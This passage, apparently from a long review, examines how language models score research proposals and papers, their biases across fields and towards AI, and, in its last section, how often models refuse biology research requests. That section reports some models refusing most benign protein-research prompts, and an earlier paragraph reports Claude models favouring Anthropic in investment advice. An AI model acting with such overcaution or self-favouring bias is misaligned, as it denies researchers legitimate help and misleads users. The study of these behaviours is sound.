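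The rankings were compared using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Gemma's correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, lower than the 0.24 between two individual reviewers. Its correlation with the reviewers' average score was 0.26, but comparing that figure with 0.24 would unfairly favour the model, because an average contains less individual error and is easier to match.

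A simple calculation shows how much the reviewers' disagreement limits these figures. Suppose each reviewer's score combines a view that all qualified reviewers share with an error of the reviewer's own. If two reviewers correlate at *ρ*, each correlates with the shared view at √*ρ*. A judge that correlates with individual reviewers at *r* then correlates with the shared view at

*c* = *r*/√*ρ*.

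With *ρ* = 0.24, even a judge that reproduced the shared view perfectly would correlate with individual reviewers at only 0.49. Applying the formula to each call gives these results:

| Call | Applications | Gemma and one reviewer | Two reviewers | Gemma and the shared view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering 1 | 524 | 0.196 | 0.242 | 0.40 |
| Engineering 2 | 709 | 0.198 | 0.301 | 0.36 |
| Social science 1 | 282 | 0.170 | 0.192 | 0.39 |
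| Social science 2 | 752 | 0.179 | 0.232 | 0.37 |

Gemma agreed slightly better with reviewers in engineering than in social science, but engineering reviewers also agreed better with each other. The difference between the fields disappears once the calculation allows for this. Thelwall and colleagues suggest the same explanation and say that four calls are too few to show that field has an effect. A single reviewer's judgements would correlate with the reviewers' shared view at 0.44 to 0.55, so in every call the model matched that view somewhat less well than one reviewer would. The formula assumes that reviewers make independent errors, and it treats any prejudice that most of them hold as part of the shared view.

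These correlations concern only rankings. Gemma's average score was also higher than the reviewers' in every call. On the reviewers' scale of 1 to 6, the difference was 0.33 and 0.39 points in the engineering calls, and 0.34 and 0.77 in the social science calls. Pooling the calls for each funder would suggest a bias of about 0.3 points in favour of social science, nearly all of it from the call with the 0.77-point difference. A general bias towards social science should have appeared in both of that field's calls. The funder supplied the applications for the 0.77-point call as plain text and the others as PDF files, which the researchers had to convert, so the format may have affected the scores.

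Gemma did worse when compared with the panellists who assessed shortlisted applications. Its scores correlated with those of individual panellists at 0.14, while panellists' scores correlated with each other at 0.38. Panellists see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably makes them agree more. If the reviewers' averages are right, someone who used Gemma to choose the better of two applications would be correct 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Thelwall and colleagues think this is too weak for final decisions but possibly useful for finding the weakest proposals, as the "la Caixa" Foundation does, or for replacing one of several reviewers.

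Sandström and Thelwall found a similar result for the Swedish medical fellowships of 1994, where six models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts'. The highest was 0.33, for Gemma 3 27B reading only titles and summaries. The models' scores correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.34, than with the experts'. When two panels had scored the same proposal, their scores correlated at 0.62, but this figure comes from only 26 proposals, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 0.32 and 0.81.

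Applicants for the fellowships could choose among disciplinary panels, but with 142 proposals, the groups were too small to show how the models treated different areas of medicine. The expert scores were also flawed, because Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold showed in 1997 that women had needed to be substantially more productive than men to receive comparable scores from these panels. Sandström and Thelwall removed personal information before the models read the proposals, so the models had less opportunity to reproduce this prejudice, which may explain some of their disagreement with the experts.

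### ChatGPT in 34 fields

The widest comparison between fields is in *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2024). Thelwall and Yaghi had ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small model from that year, score up to 200 British articles in each of the 34 fields of the 2021 Research Excellence Framework. The model scored each article 30 times from its title and abstract. Because the Framework's scores for individual articles had been destroyed, the researchers used the average score of the department that submitted each article. They took about half the articles in each field from the highest-scoring departments and half from the lowest, to make that average a better guide to an article's quality.

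The correlation was positive in every field except clinical medicine, where it was −0.12. It was 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience but 0.08 in philosophy, and was generally weakest in the arts and humanities. Thelwall and Yaghi warn that choosing extreme departments inflates these figures. *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) later reported much lower averages across fields, with 0.285 for ChatGPT 4o, 0.252 for ChatGPT 4o-mini and 0.239 for Gemma 3 27B.

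The high correlation in psychology may reflect topic more than quality. Articles from the top department, at Imperial College London, were mainly about neuroscience, including a study of nerve regeneration in injured rodents. Those from the lowest-scoring departments included research on psychotherapists' experience of working remotely during the pandemic. A judge that preferred neuroscience to interview studies, whatever their quality, would have reproduced much of the difference between the departments. To find out whether ChatGPT could recognise good work, an evaluator would need to compare its scores with expert scores separately for neuroscience articles and interview studies.

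The Imperial article with the lowest ChatGPT score reported an international trial of music therapy for autistic children. Thelwall and Yaghi note that the trial found no benefit, which may explain the score, although showing that a widely used therapy does not work is clearly significant.

A partly different set of articles gave almost the same correlation for clinical medicine, so the result was not a fluke of sampling. Restoring headings such as "Aim", which the researchers had removed from the abstracts, only raised the correlation to −0.035. The researchers suggest that clinical authors may describe their findings cautiously because doctors may act on them. One trial of a treatment for high blood pressure concluded only that it might be useful alongside other therapies, while a laboratory study of how the brain regulates blood sugar claimed significant insight into the mechanism. A model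 that takes such claims at face value would underrate the trial.

Thelwall cites a later comparison that supports this explanation. Relative to departmental averages, ChatGPT 4o-mini gave higher scores to theoretical biology, such as genetics, than to clinical studies with patients. GPT-OSS-120B similarly favoured research on genes over research on patients, so the comparison provides some evidence that this pattern reflects bias rather than differences in quality. The evidence is indirect because a department's average may be a poor guide to the quality of its clinical work.

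Compared with the experts, ChatGPT also tended to overrate articles in the health and natural sciences, geography, archaeology, history and theology, and to underrate those in architecture and sport. Clinical medicine was among the overrated fields, even though ChatGPT ranked its articles no better than chance. Thelwall and Yaghi suspect that ChatGPT gives higher scores to the definite findings of quantitative research, but this does not explain why it overrated history and theology.

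Models agree with experts far better on some other documents, such as the statements British departments also submit about their research environment, which combine narrative with statistics. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) found correlations with expert scores above 0.7 in 14 of the 34 fields and between 0.6 and 0.7 in another 13. One likely reason for the closer agreement is that experts had scored each statement, whereas the only expert scores available for the articles were departmental averages. Weak agreement in a field can therefore come from the reference standard as well as from the model's knowledge of the field.

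### How a high correlation can hide a penalty

The results for clinical medicine show that a model can overrate a field and still rank its papers badly. The reverse is also possible. Suppose a funder receives five virology and five nursing proposals, and experts score them from 1 to 6. A model agrees exactly with the experts about virology but takes 0.9 points off every nursing proposal:

| Proposal | Experts' score | Model's score | Experts' rank | Model's rank |
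|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology A | 5.8 | 5.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Nursing A | 5.6 | 4.7 | 2 | 4 |
| Nursing B | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Virology B | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4 | 2 |
| Virology C | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Nursing C | 4.4 | 3.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Nursing D | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7 | 8 |
| Virology D | 3.4 | 3.4 | 8 | 7 |
| Nursing E | 2.4 | 1.5 | 9 | 10 |
| Virology E | 2.2 | 2.2 | 10 | 9 |

The Spearman correlation between the scores is 0.88, and the Pearson correlation is 0.94. Either would be unusually high for a real judge. Within each field, the correlation is 1. But if the funder can afford only three grants, the experts would choose two nursing proposals and one in virology, while the model would choose three in virology.

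Correlation is insensitive to such a penalty because most of the variation in scores is between good and bad proposals within a field. For two fields of equal size with the same average expert score, the overall Pearson correlation is

*r*<sub>overall</sub> = *r*<sub>within</sub>/√(1 + *p*²/4),

where *r*<sub>within</sub> is the correlation inside each field and *p* is the penalty, measured in standard deviations of the model's scores within a field. A penalty of a full standard deviation lowers a perfect correlation to 0.89. It lowers a more realistic 0.40 to 0.36, a difference that an evaluator could easily put down to chance.

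Correlation depends little on the level of the scores. In *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?*, ChatGPT 4o and Gemma 3 27B had similar correlations with the departmental averages, but ChatGPT's mean score was 3.22 and Gemma's was 2.66. A gap of that size between two fields would severely penalise the lower-scoring one.

Adjusting all of a model's scores by the same formula will not remove the penalty, because the adjustment treats both fields alike. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) found that differences between domains persisted after such a correction. It also found that telling models to score lower, and giving them past papers for reference, brought their average score closer to the human average but made their rankings worse.

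Thelwall and Kurt (2024) found in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* that ChatGPT 4o-mini's average scores rose with publication date across 117,650 articles from 26 fields, and they recommend adjusting for field and year separately. Subtracting each field's average score would remove the nursing penalty, but also any real difference in quality between the fields. Losing that difference does no harm when a funder ranks nursing proposals against each other, but it matters when nursing and virology proposals compete for the same money.

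An evaluator with expert scores can instead report the average difference between the model's scores and the experts' for each field, along with the correlation between the two within that field. In the example, the average difference would be 0 for virology and −0.9 for nursing, which would make the problem obvious.

### Scientists as judges of ideas about their own work

Bao and colleagues collected a much larger set of expert judgements. They drew on 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and invited 112,101 authors to rate hypotheses that models had proposed for their papers. About 6% took part. After removing careless and incomplete responses, they had 25,139 sets of ratings, each scoring a hypothesis from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and appeal as a project. Those who replied resembled those who did not in age, publications,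 citations and previous work with AI.

Authors know the background to their own papers better than almost anyone, so they are well qualified to judge. But they also have a stake in their own explanations, and they knew that a machine had written the alternative hypotheses. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue these hypotheses, even though they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or probable.

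The researchers then gave the same rating task to three models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on novelty, feasibility or probability. The scientists gave weak ideas very low ratings, but the models rated almost every idea in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

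These correlations pool all four fields, so they could hide a penalty like the one in the nursing example. The differences between fields that Bao and colleagues report are in the scientists' ratings. Social scientists rated the ideas slightly lower for quality and were less willing to pursue them. Willingness was 8% higher in medicine than in social science, or about 0.23 points on the nine-point scale after adjusting for the idea's ratings and other factors. This gap was only 0.04 points among the least-cited third of scientists, compared with 0.37 among the most-cited third. It therefore seems to reflect who was rating the ideas as much as the ideas themselves.

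Scientists in different fields also gave different weight to how probable an idea seemed. When a scientist rated one idea a point more probable than another, their willingness to pursue it was higher by about 0.33 points in biology and medicine and by 0.27 in social science. A model judge that gave probability the same weight everywhere would differ slightly from the experts in at least one field, even if it had no preference for any topic. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that a rating of 6 means the same thing in every discipline.

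In a separate test, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the novelty of both the models' hypotheses and the authors' own. DeepSeek gave the models' hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Both judges rated the two groups about equally on feasibility and probability. In the survey, authors rated only the models' hypotheses, so there is no expert comparison of novelty to show whether the large gap in favour of model-written ideas reflects bias. The gap is still reason for caution about using models to choose between human and machine proposals, especially as the judges' novelty ratings agreed poorly with those of experts.

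Training on experts' ratings brought model judgements closer to those of the experts. Bao and colleagues built a reward model from Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, using pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. On new pairs, the biology version chose the hypothesis that the scientist had rated more novel 69% of the time, and the social science version 64%. Model judges that rated each hypothesis separately did so 30% to 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing, apparently because they often gave both hypotheses nearly the same rating. When the researchers asked these judges to compare the two hypotheses directly, accuracy rose to between 53% and 61%, but the answers changed when the researchers rephrased the question in a logically equivalent way.

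The researchers point out that their reward models exceed the 61% agreement between independent reviewers of conference papers. This is only a rough benchmark, because the reviewers compared whole papers by different authors, while the reward models compared short hypotheses about the same paper.

Both hypotheses in a training pair come from the same paper, and therefore the same field, so the experts' ratings give a general reward model no information about how biology should score relative to social science. Adding two points to the reward for every biology hypothesis would change neither the training penalty nor the accuracy on new pairs, since both depend only on the difference between the two rewards in a pair. Any tendency to score one field higher would have to come from elsewhere, such as the underlying language model. This does not matter for choosing among ideas for one paper, but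 a funder comparing ideas from different fields would be relying on differences in reward that were neither trained nor tested against the experts' ratings.

### Learning a field's taste from its journals

Expert ratings are expensive, but every field has a record of which journals accepted which papers. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models on that record in eight disciplines. They reduced each article to a short pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing, without its methods, results, authors or journal. The models learned to predict whether the journal's tier was exceptional, strong, fair or limited. The researchers trained them on between 2,094 and 5,593 articles per field and tested them on others published after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier.

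Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The highest-scoring trained model in each field was right between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology) of the time. Two leading general models without this training, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 High, averaged 34.3% and 30.9% across the eight fields.

In management, the researchers also tested 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and 11 leading models available in March 2026:

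| Judge, in management | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 general models | 31.1% |
| Average individual expert | 36.2% |
| Majority of experts, excluding ties | 41.6% |
| Best trained model | 59.2% |

Six of the 11 general models never placed a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. The experts often disagreed with each other about the exact tier. Their agreement was only 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though it was higher (0.307) on a measure that gives credit for near misses. Seniority, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict which experts would be accurate.

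Choosing the correct tier requires knowing where a field's tier boundaries lie as well as which ideas are better. When Gong and colleagues instead showed models two management pitches and asked which was better, GPT-4.1 chose the one from the higher tier 76.0% of the time without training on journal tiers and 84.3% with it. GPT-5.2 High did so 78.7% of the time without that training. Since models could already order pairs fairly well without the training, much of its apparent advantage comes from learning where the boundaries lie.

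Gong and colleagues describe what their models learned as "scientific taste". The models may instead have learned the field's prestige order, in which case the researchers deliberately taught them a bias. The researchers call a journal's tier an institutional proxy for a field's evaluation, not a true measure of quality. For the field of management, members of the team assigned the journals to tiers. Under this scoring, an editor who marked down a leading journal's pitches because they thought it published too much fashionable theory would count as wrong.

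The researchers argue that surface cues cannot explain the results, because the same models scored close to chance before training. But training is how a model would learn which cues matter. If leading psychology journals published more neuroscience and less research on teaching than other psychology journals, a model could learn to put neuroscience in the top tier without being able to recognise good neuroscience. An untrained model might not have learned this pattern, so it could score at chance even if the trained model relied on it.

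A test with shorter inputs gives better evidence that the trained GPT-4.1 did not depend mainly on polished theoretical language. When the researchers cut the management pitches down to brief statements of the idea, it still scored 49.2%, compared with 55.0% on the full pitches. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it evidently did depend on the longer text. Both models could still have used topic as a cue, because even a one-sentence idea reveals its topic.

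To separate taste from prestige, evaluators could test the models on pitches about the same narrow topic from journals in different tiers. They could also have experts rate pitches without knowing the journals, then check whether the models' predictions match those ratings among pitches from the same tier. If accuracy fell to chance within topics, the models would have learned which subjects prestigious journals publish and little about the quality of individual ideas.

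Until someone runs such tests, the safest reading is that the models predict how a field's journals would sort an idea. Such predictions may help an author decide where to submit, but a funder who relied on them would let past editorial preferences influence which studies take place. Gong and colleagues propose using the models' confidence to fast-track the clearest cases, since accuracy averaged 94.6% on the tenth of pitches with the highest confidence. Those pitches probably most resemble what each tier already publishes, so unusual ideas would benefit least from the fast track.

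The test also cannot show whether a model favours one discipline over another. By design, every field has the same number of pitches in each tier, so the correct average is the same for sociology as for economics.

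## Testing whether models favour artificial intelligence as a field

To test whether a model favours one discipline over another, an evaluator needs a quantity that means the same thing in both, such as salary or number of graduates. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, used salaries and graduate numbers to test whether models favour artificial intelligence (AI). They tested 11 models from nine developers, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with step-by-step reasoning off or kept to a minimum.

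### How often models recommend AI

The researchers first asked each model 100 questions about investments, study, careers and startups, such as "What are the top 5 fields to study right now?" Each answer was a ranked list of five items. AI appeared in 75.18% of the 1,100 lists, and its average rank when it appeared was 1.23. It was in about 99% of the lists about study and startups, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investments.

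Trabelsi and colleagues call this result prominence (how often a model recommends a field) rather than bias, because there is no correct number of lists for AI to appear in. Recommending AI may be good advice for many students. The questions also favour AI. The researchers asked what is best or most promising at the moment, and they cite evidence that such wording makes models recommend AI more often. Two-fifths of the startup questions asked for software ideas, and any idea containing a compound such as "AI-powered" counted as AI.

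### Estimating salaries

The salary experiment uses as its reference standard the applications that American employers must file to hire foreign workers for specialised jobs on H-1B visas, which the government publishes. Trabelsi and colleagues matched 1,002 applications with AI-related job titles with 1,002 others from the same year, occupation, state, industry and official wage level. Each model estimated the yearly salary from the job's title, occupation, industry, city and number of positions.

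On average, the models overestimated the recorded wage by 11.03% for AI jobs and 3.51% for other jobs, a difference of 7.52 percentage points. All 11 models showed this gap, which ranged from 4.6 to 18.9 points.

The researchers then changed only the title. They used 495 pairs, each with one AI job and one other job, and had the models estimate both jobs under both titles. If *E*(*t*, *j*) is the estimate for job *j* with title *t*, the effect of the AI title in one pair is

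Δ = ½ [log *E*(AI, AI job) − log *E*(other, AI job) + log *E*(AI, other job) − log *E*(other, other job)].

Suppose a model estimates the AI job's salary at $132,000 with its own title and $120,000 with the other job's title, and the other job's salary at $110,000 with the AI title and $100,000 with its own. The AI job gets a higher estimate under either title because of its other details, but the AI title adds 10% to the estimate for each job, so Δ = log 1.10. Across all pairs and models, the AI title raised the estimate by 10.17% (95% confidence interval 8.99% to 11.35%).

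The recorded wages of the AI jobs were only 2.66% higher than those of their partners. The models' response to the title corresponds to a wage ratio of 1.1017, which is about 7.3% higher than the recorded ratio of 1.0266.

### What the recorded wage leaves out

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the recorded figure is the prevailing wage and not what the employer pays. The US Department of Labor's *Prevailing Wages* defines this as the average wage of similarly employed workers in an occupation and area. The department's *Improving Wage Protections for the Temporary and Permanent Employment* (2026) explains that an H-1B employer must pay at least the prevailing wage or what it pays its own comparable staff, whichever is higher. The prevailing wage is therefore a legal minimum that depends on the occupation, the area and one of four levels of seniority.

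Matched jobs have the same occupation, state and level, so their prevailing wages should be similar whatever their titles. Most of the 2.66% premium may come from differences between cities. The prevailing wage is a legal minimum, so it can't account for any real AI premium, although Trabelsi and colleagues argue that their benchmark does. If employers pay machine-learning engineers 10% more than other software developers, the prevailing wage will not show it, and a model whose estimates reflect the extra pay will seem biased. The applications also state what the employer offers to pay, so somebody could repeat the analysis with that figure.

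Matching on seniority creates another problem, because the models did not receive the wage level. Suppose junior jobs pay $100,000 and senior jobs $150,000, and that half of AI jobs are senior but only 40% of other jobs are. A model given only the job title should estimate $125,000 for an AI job and $120,000 for any other job. Matching gives both groups the same mix of junior and senior jobs, and therefore the same average pay, so this accurate model would appear to favour AI by about 4%. Giving the models the wage level would remove this problem.

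The experiment shows that an AI title raises the models' estimates, but not that the estimates are too high compared with what people in those jobs earn.

### Counting degrees

The degree experiment has a better standard for judging the models' estimates, because the actual number of awards is known. Trabelsi and colleagues used federal records of the degrees and certificates that American institutions awarded from 2022 to 2024. They matched 304 yearly totals from AI programmes with 304 from programmes in neighbouring fields, such as computer science and information security, at similar institutions with similar numbers of awards the year before. The models received the previous year's total and estimated the current one.

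No awards were made in 209 of the 608 cases, which makes an ordinary percentage error impossible to calculate. The researchers therefore measured the error as

*e* = log [(1 + estimate)/(1 + actual)].

By this measure, the ratio of estimated to actual awards was 28.47% higher for AI programmes than for their neighbours (95% confidence interval 12.80% to 46.32%). This is not the same as predicting 28% more graduates, because small programmes can affect the result a great deal. Estimating one award when there were none gives a ratio of 2, whereas estimating 51 when there were 50 gives a ratio of 1.02.

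Many of the AI programmes were also new. About 27% of the AI totals eligible for the study had no record from the previous year, compared with 7% of the others. A new degree may take years to produce its first graduates, and a model that doesn't allow for this will overestimate. The researchers matched programmes on whether they had an earlier record, but a missing record may be more likely to mean a new programme in AI than in an older subject. Among programmes with a record, the difference fell to 14.57%, with an interval of 0.28% to 30.89%. Trabelsi and colleagues accept that the age of the programmes explains part of the original figure. The smaller estimate is the better guide to the models' leaning, but it is only just distinguishable from zero.

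If each model had a general leaning towards AI, the models with the largest effect in one experiment should tend to have large effects in the others:

| Model | Lists that include AI | Extra overestimate of AI salaries (points) | Extra overestimate of AI awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71% | 18.9 | 26% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 73% | 8.8 | 74% |
| Grok 4.3 | 65% | 8.1 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% | 8.0 | 92% |
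| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85% | 7.4 | 12% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81% | 5.9 | 10% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 5.8 | 22% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 81% | 5.6 | 7% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 57% | 5.0 | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 4.6 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82% | 4.6 | 13% |

The rank correlation between the salary and award columns is only 0.20, and both columns correlate slightly negatively with the lists. Eleven models are too few to rule out a moderate connection, but these correlations don't suggest that one underlying attitude produces all three results. An evaluator who found that a model overestimates AI salaries could not safely predict how it would treat AI in another task.

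### What a label swap can show

In a label swap, an evaluator changes one label and leaves the rest of the input alone, so a consistent change in the output must come from the label. The swap doesn't reveal the correct answer under the new label. If an evaluator relabels a database job as a machine-learning job, for example, nobody has recorded what that job would pay under the new title. The new title is evidence about the work, since an employer who uses it may want rarer skills. A good estimator might therefore raise its estimate, but the swap can't show how large the increase should be.

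Swapping names avoids this difficulty when the name doesn't affect the correct answer. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two AI research ideas had performed better in published experiments. It chose correctly for 77% of pairs. They then added the names of famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to descriptions of the losing ideas. The names could not change which idea had won, so a large drop in accuracy would have shown that the system relied on reputation, but accuracy did not drop much.

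Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 252 conference papers by changing the listed university, which makes a paper no better or worse. Their results also show that a coarse scale can hide an effect. For accepted papers, one small model, Ministral 8B, gave the same whole-number rating in 94.2% of comparisons between a highly ranked university and a lower-ranked one. When the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability, the highly ranked university received the higher rating in 68.6% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 26.6%. Whole-number ratings are less sensitive than salaries in dollars, so evaluators who swap labels on papers should use these averages where they can.

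Howell and colleagues removed the authors' names from ten manuscripts, but GPT-4o-mini could still identify who wrote six of them, so the researchers had to reword the titles and abstracts. Changing a paper's field is harder than hiding its authors, because the paper's question, methods, vocabulary and references all reveal the field, and changing them all would make it a different paper.

Another difficulty is that models often change their answers after any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. Without the paraphrases for comparison, the 14.9% would look like evidence of gender bias.

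This objection is weaker against the salary swap. The rate at which answers change counts every change, whatever its direction, whereas Trabelsi and colleagues averaged rises and falls together. In that average, the effects of random sensitivity to wording should mostly cancel out and would not produce a consistent 10% rise.

However, Yang and colleagues also point out that an edit changes several things at once, and the salary swap replaced whole job titles. Replacing "Programmer Analyst" with "Senior Machine Learning Scientist", for example, would change the apparent seniority as well as the field. Trabelsi and colleagues would have preferred to change only the reference to AI, but too few matched jobs had titles that differed only in that reference. Swapping in other specialised titles, from cybersecurity or cloud computing, would help show whether the models respond to AI in particular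 or to any title that sounds advanced.

### Where the leaning might come from

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate AI with growth and success from enthusiastic training text. This would explain why models from nine developers all favour AI. But the same text may contain accurate reports of high pay in AI, so we can't tell from the salary results whether the models learned enthusiasm or facts. The degree results are better evidence of enthusiasm, because accurate records of graduate numbers would not lead a model to overestimate them. However, a model could also have overestimated them because it learned that AI education is growing quickly and applied that trend to programmes too new to have graduates.

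Outdated salary information could have a similar effect. If a model learned about AI pay mostly from boom-time data, its estimates for quieter years would be too high, and the error would be larger for AI than for fields where pay changes slowly. An evaluator could check this by comparing the error across the three years of applications. Outdated information should produce errors that vary by year, while general enthusiasm for AI should raise the estimates in every year.

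Post-training is also a plausible source. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) compared the brands that models name with the ones they recommend. When asked to name a web browser, most of the 102 models answered Chrome, but when asked to recommend one, most answered Firefox. Parikh traced such switches through three series of open models with published versions from each stage of training. The base models already tended to mention the recommended brand in sentences that gave advice. The largest change came with direct preference optimisation, a form of post-training that teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. It raised the probability of the recommended brand over the more obvious one by 11 to 24 percentage points.

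In 260,000 pairs of training answers, the better answer named the relevant recommended brand only three times. Post-training could therefore change which fields a model recommends even if none of the examples compared fields. But the training moved brand recommendations away from the market leader, and AI is now the obvious answer to many questions about careers. If the same happened with fields, this kind of training might make models recommend AI less often. The three series came from one laboratory and had similar training, so other developers' methods may have different effects.

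Developers might also produce models that favour their own products. In Parikh's tests, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, compared with 15% for other companies' models. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mentioned an investment the user was considering. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI, although the user's choice does not affect whether the bubble bursts. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI. Favouring one company is different from favouring a whole field, and it would not explain why models from IBM and Meta also overestimated AI salaries.

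Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that standing instructions may contribute to the bias by telling a model that it is an AI assistant. Their own experiments count against this, since the instructions described the model as a "salary estimation assistant" in one test and a "numerical forecasting system" in another. A self-description learned in post-training could still have an effect.

Evaluators could help separate these explanations by repeating the title swap on an open model's base version and each later version. They could give the base model a job description that ends just before the salary, then compare the probabilities it assigns to different amounts under the two titles.

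### From careers to research

Trabelsi and colleagues studied careers, salaries and degrees, and did not ask models to judge any research, so their results are only weak evidence that models would also overrate AI papers or proposals. A model might associate AI with high pay and rapid growth yet score an AI paper low because the paper resembles thousands of others. Thelwall found that Gemma 3 27B gave machine learning relatively high scores, but had no expert scores to show whether they were justified.

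A direct test could swap the stated department and keywords on papers that could belong to either statistics or machine learning, after experts from both fields had confirmed that the change should not affect the score. To suggest a preference for AI, the difference in scores would need to exceed the effect of a paraphrase and the effect of a swap between two fields unrelated to AI. The test would still cover only papers on the border between the two fields, which a model might treat differently from work at the centre of AI.

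## When a model judges research too risky to help with

Refusing to help with research is a judgement of it, even without a score. An assistant that helps botanists with their protocols but turns virologists away treats virology worse, whatever the reason. Sometimes the difference is deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists virology, toxicology and molecular design as subjects that Claude Fable 5, then the company's leading public model, would not answer questions about. The system passed those requests to a less capable model.

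Models are designed to refuse requests on some research topics more often than on others. To call this a field bias, an evaluator needs a standard for which requests a model should refuse, and the people who measure refusals do not agree on one.

### The same task with three different targets

Refusal rates differ widely between models. *Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025), an early test of four models, found that they refused between 0% and 73% of a set of questions, most of them about controlled drugs. The questions were not matched, so the test could not show which feature of a question led to a refusal.

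For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 matched sets of three prompts. Within each set, they asked for the same kind of help with designing or analysing a protein. The benign prompt concerns a human protein with no biosecurity flag. The borderline prompt concerns a protein from a microbe that requires a high-containment laboratory or is on the World Health Organization's priority list. The high-risk prompt, which the researchers call "dual-use" because such work can help or harm, concerns a toxin or a protein from a microbe under the strictest controls. The wording also varies a little within the published example, but such small differences should mostly average out over 47 sets.

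In May 2026 the researchers sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models, and other language models classified the responses. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Across all models, the rate was 20.0% for benign prompts, 33.6% for borderline ones and 41.8% for high-risk ones.

Refusals also depended on the type of work. When the target was a harmless human protein, Anthropic's four models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues suggest that models refuse more often when somebody could use the answer more directly.

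The researchers all work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company that works on AI for science and so has an interest in models that help with research. They have published the 141 prompts and their data, so others can check the results. The rates describe only the services of May 2026, and developers have released many newer models since.

### Youden's J

A model can reach a high refusal rate by refusing everything. Weidener and colleagues therefore use Youden's *J*, a measure from medical testing that subtracts a test's false alarms from its correct detections. In their version,

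*J* = refusal rate for high-risk prompts − refusal rate for benign prompts.

A model's score is the percentage of high-risk prompts it refuses minus the percentage of benign prompts it refuses. A model that refused every high-risk prompt and no benign one would score 100 points, and one that refused both equally often would score zero. xAI's Grok 4.20 has the highest score, 78.7 points (81.7 − 3.0), although it ranks seventh by overall refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 refuses most often but scores only 3.8 points (95.3 − 91.5).

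The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that openly seek harm and have no research purpose. Using these in place of the high-risk prompts gives a second *J*:

| Model | Benign prompts refused | High-risk prompts refused | *J* (points) | *J* with openly harmful prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 | 97.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 37.8 | 6.4 |
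| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 | 92.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 | 8.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks eighth of the 19 models on the first measure but second on the other, because it refuses openly harmful requests and usually gives at least partial help with research on dangerous targets. Whether this is good judgement depends on whether it should help with such research.

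### Filters as a rival explanation

After adjustment for the task and the risk class, Anthropic's models had about 21 times the odds of refusing that the other models had. With only 18 models compared, the plausible range is wide, from about 6 to 78. Of the 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same reason, a safety policy, so an evaluator has less cause to suspect that these models learned from their training text to associate biology with danger. Weidener and colleagues interpret the difference as an effect of the access path, which includes the company's filters as well as the model.

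The 99.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers' rules assign that reason automatically when a provider's filter blocks a response. Their follow-up test with 36 of the prompts is more persuasive. Nearly all the refusals from two Anthropic models were blocked responses, and changing the standing instructions moved each model's refusal rate by less than seven percentage points. By contrast, Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate went from 0% to 86.7% when the instructions were to refuse if in doubt.

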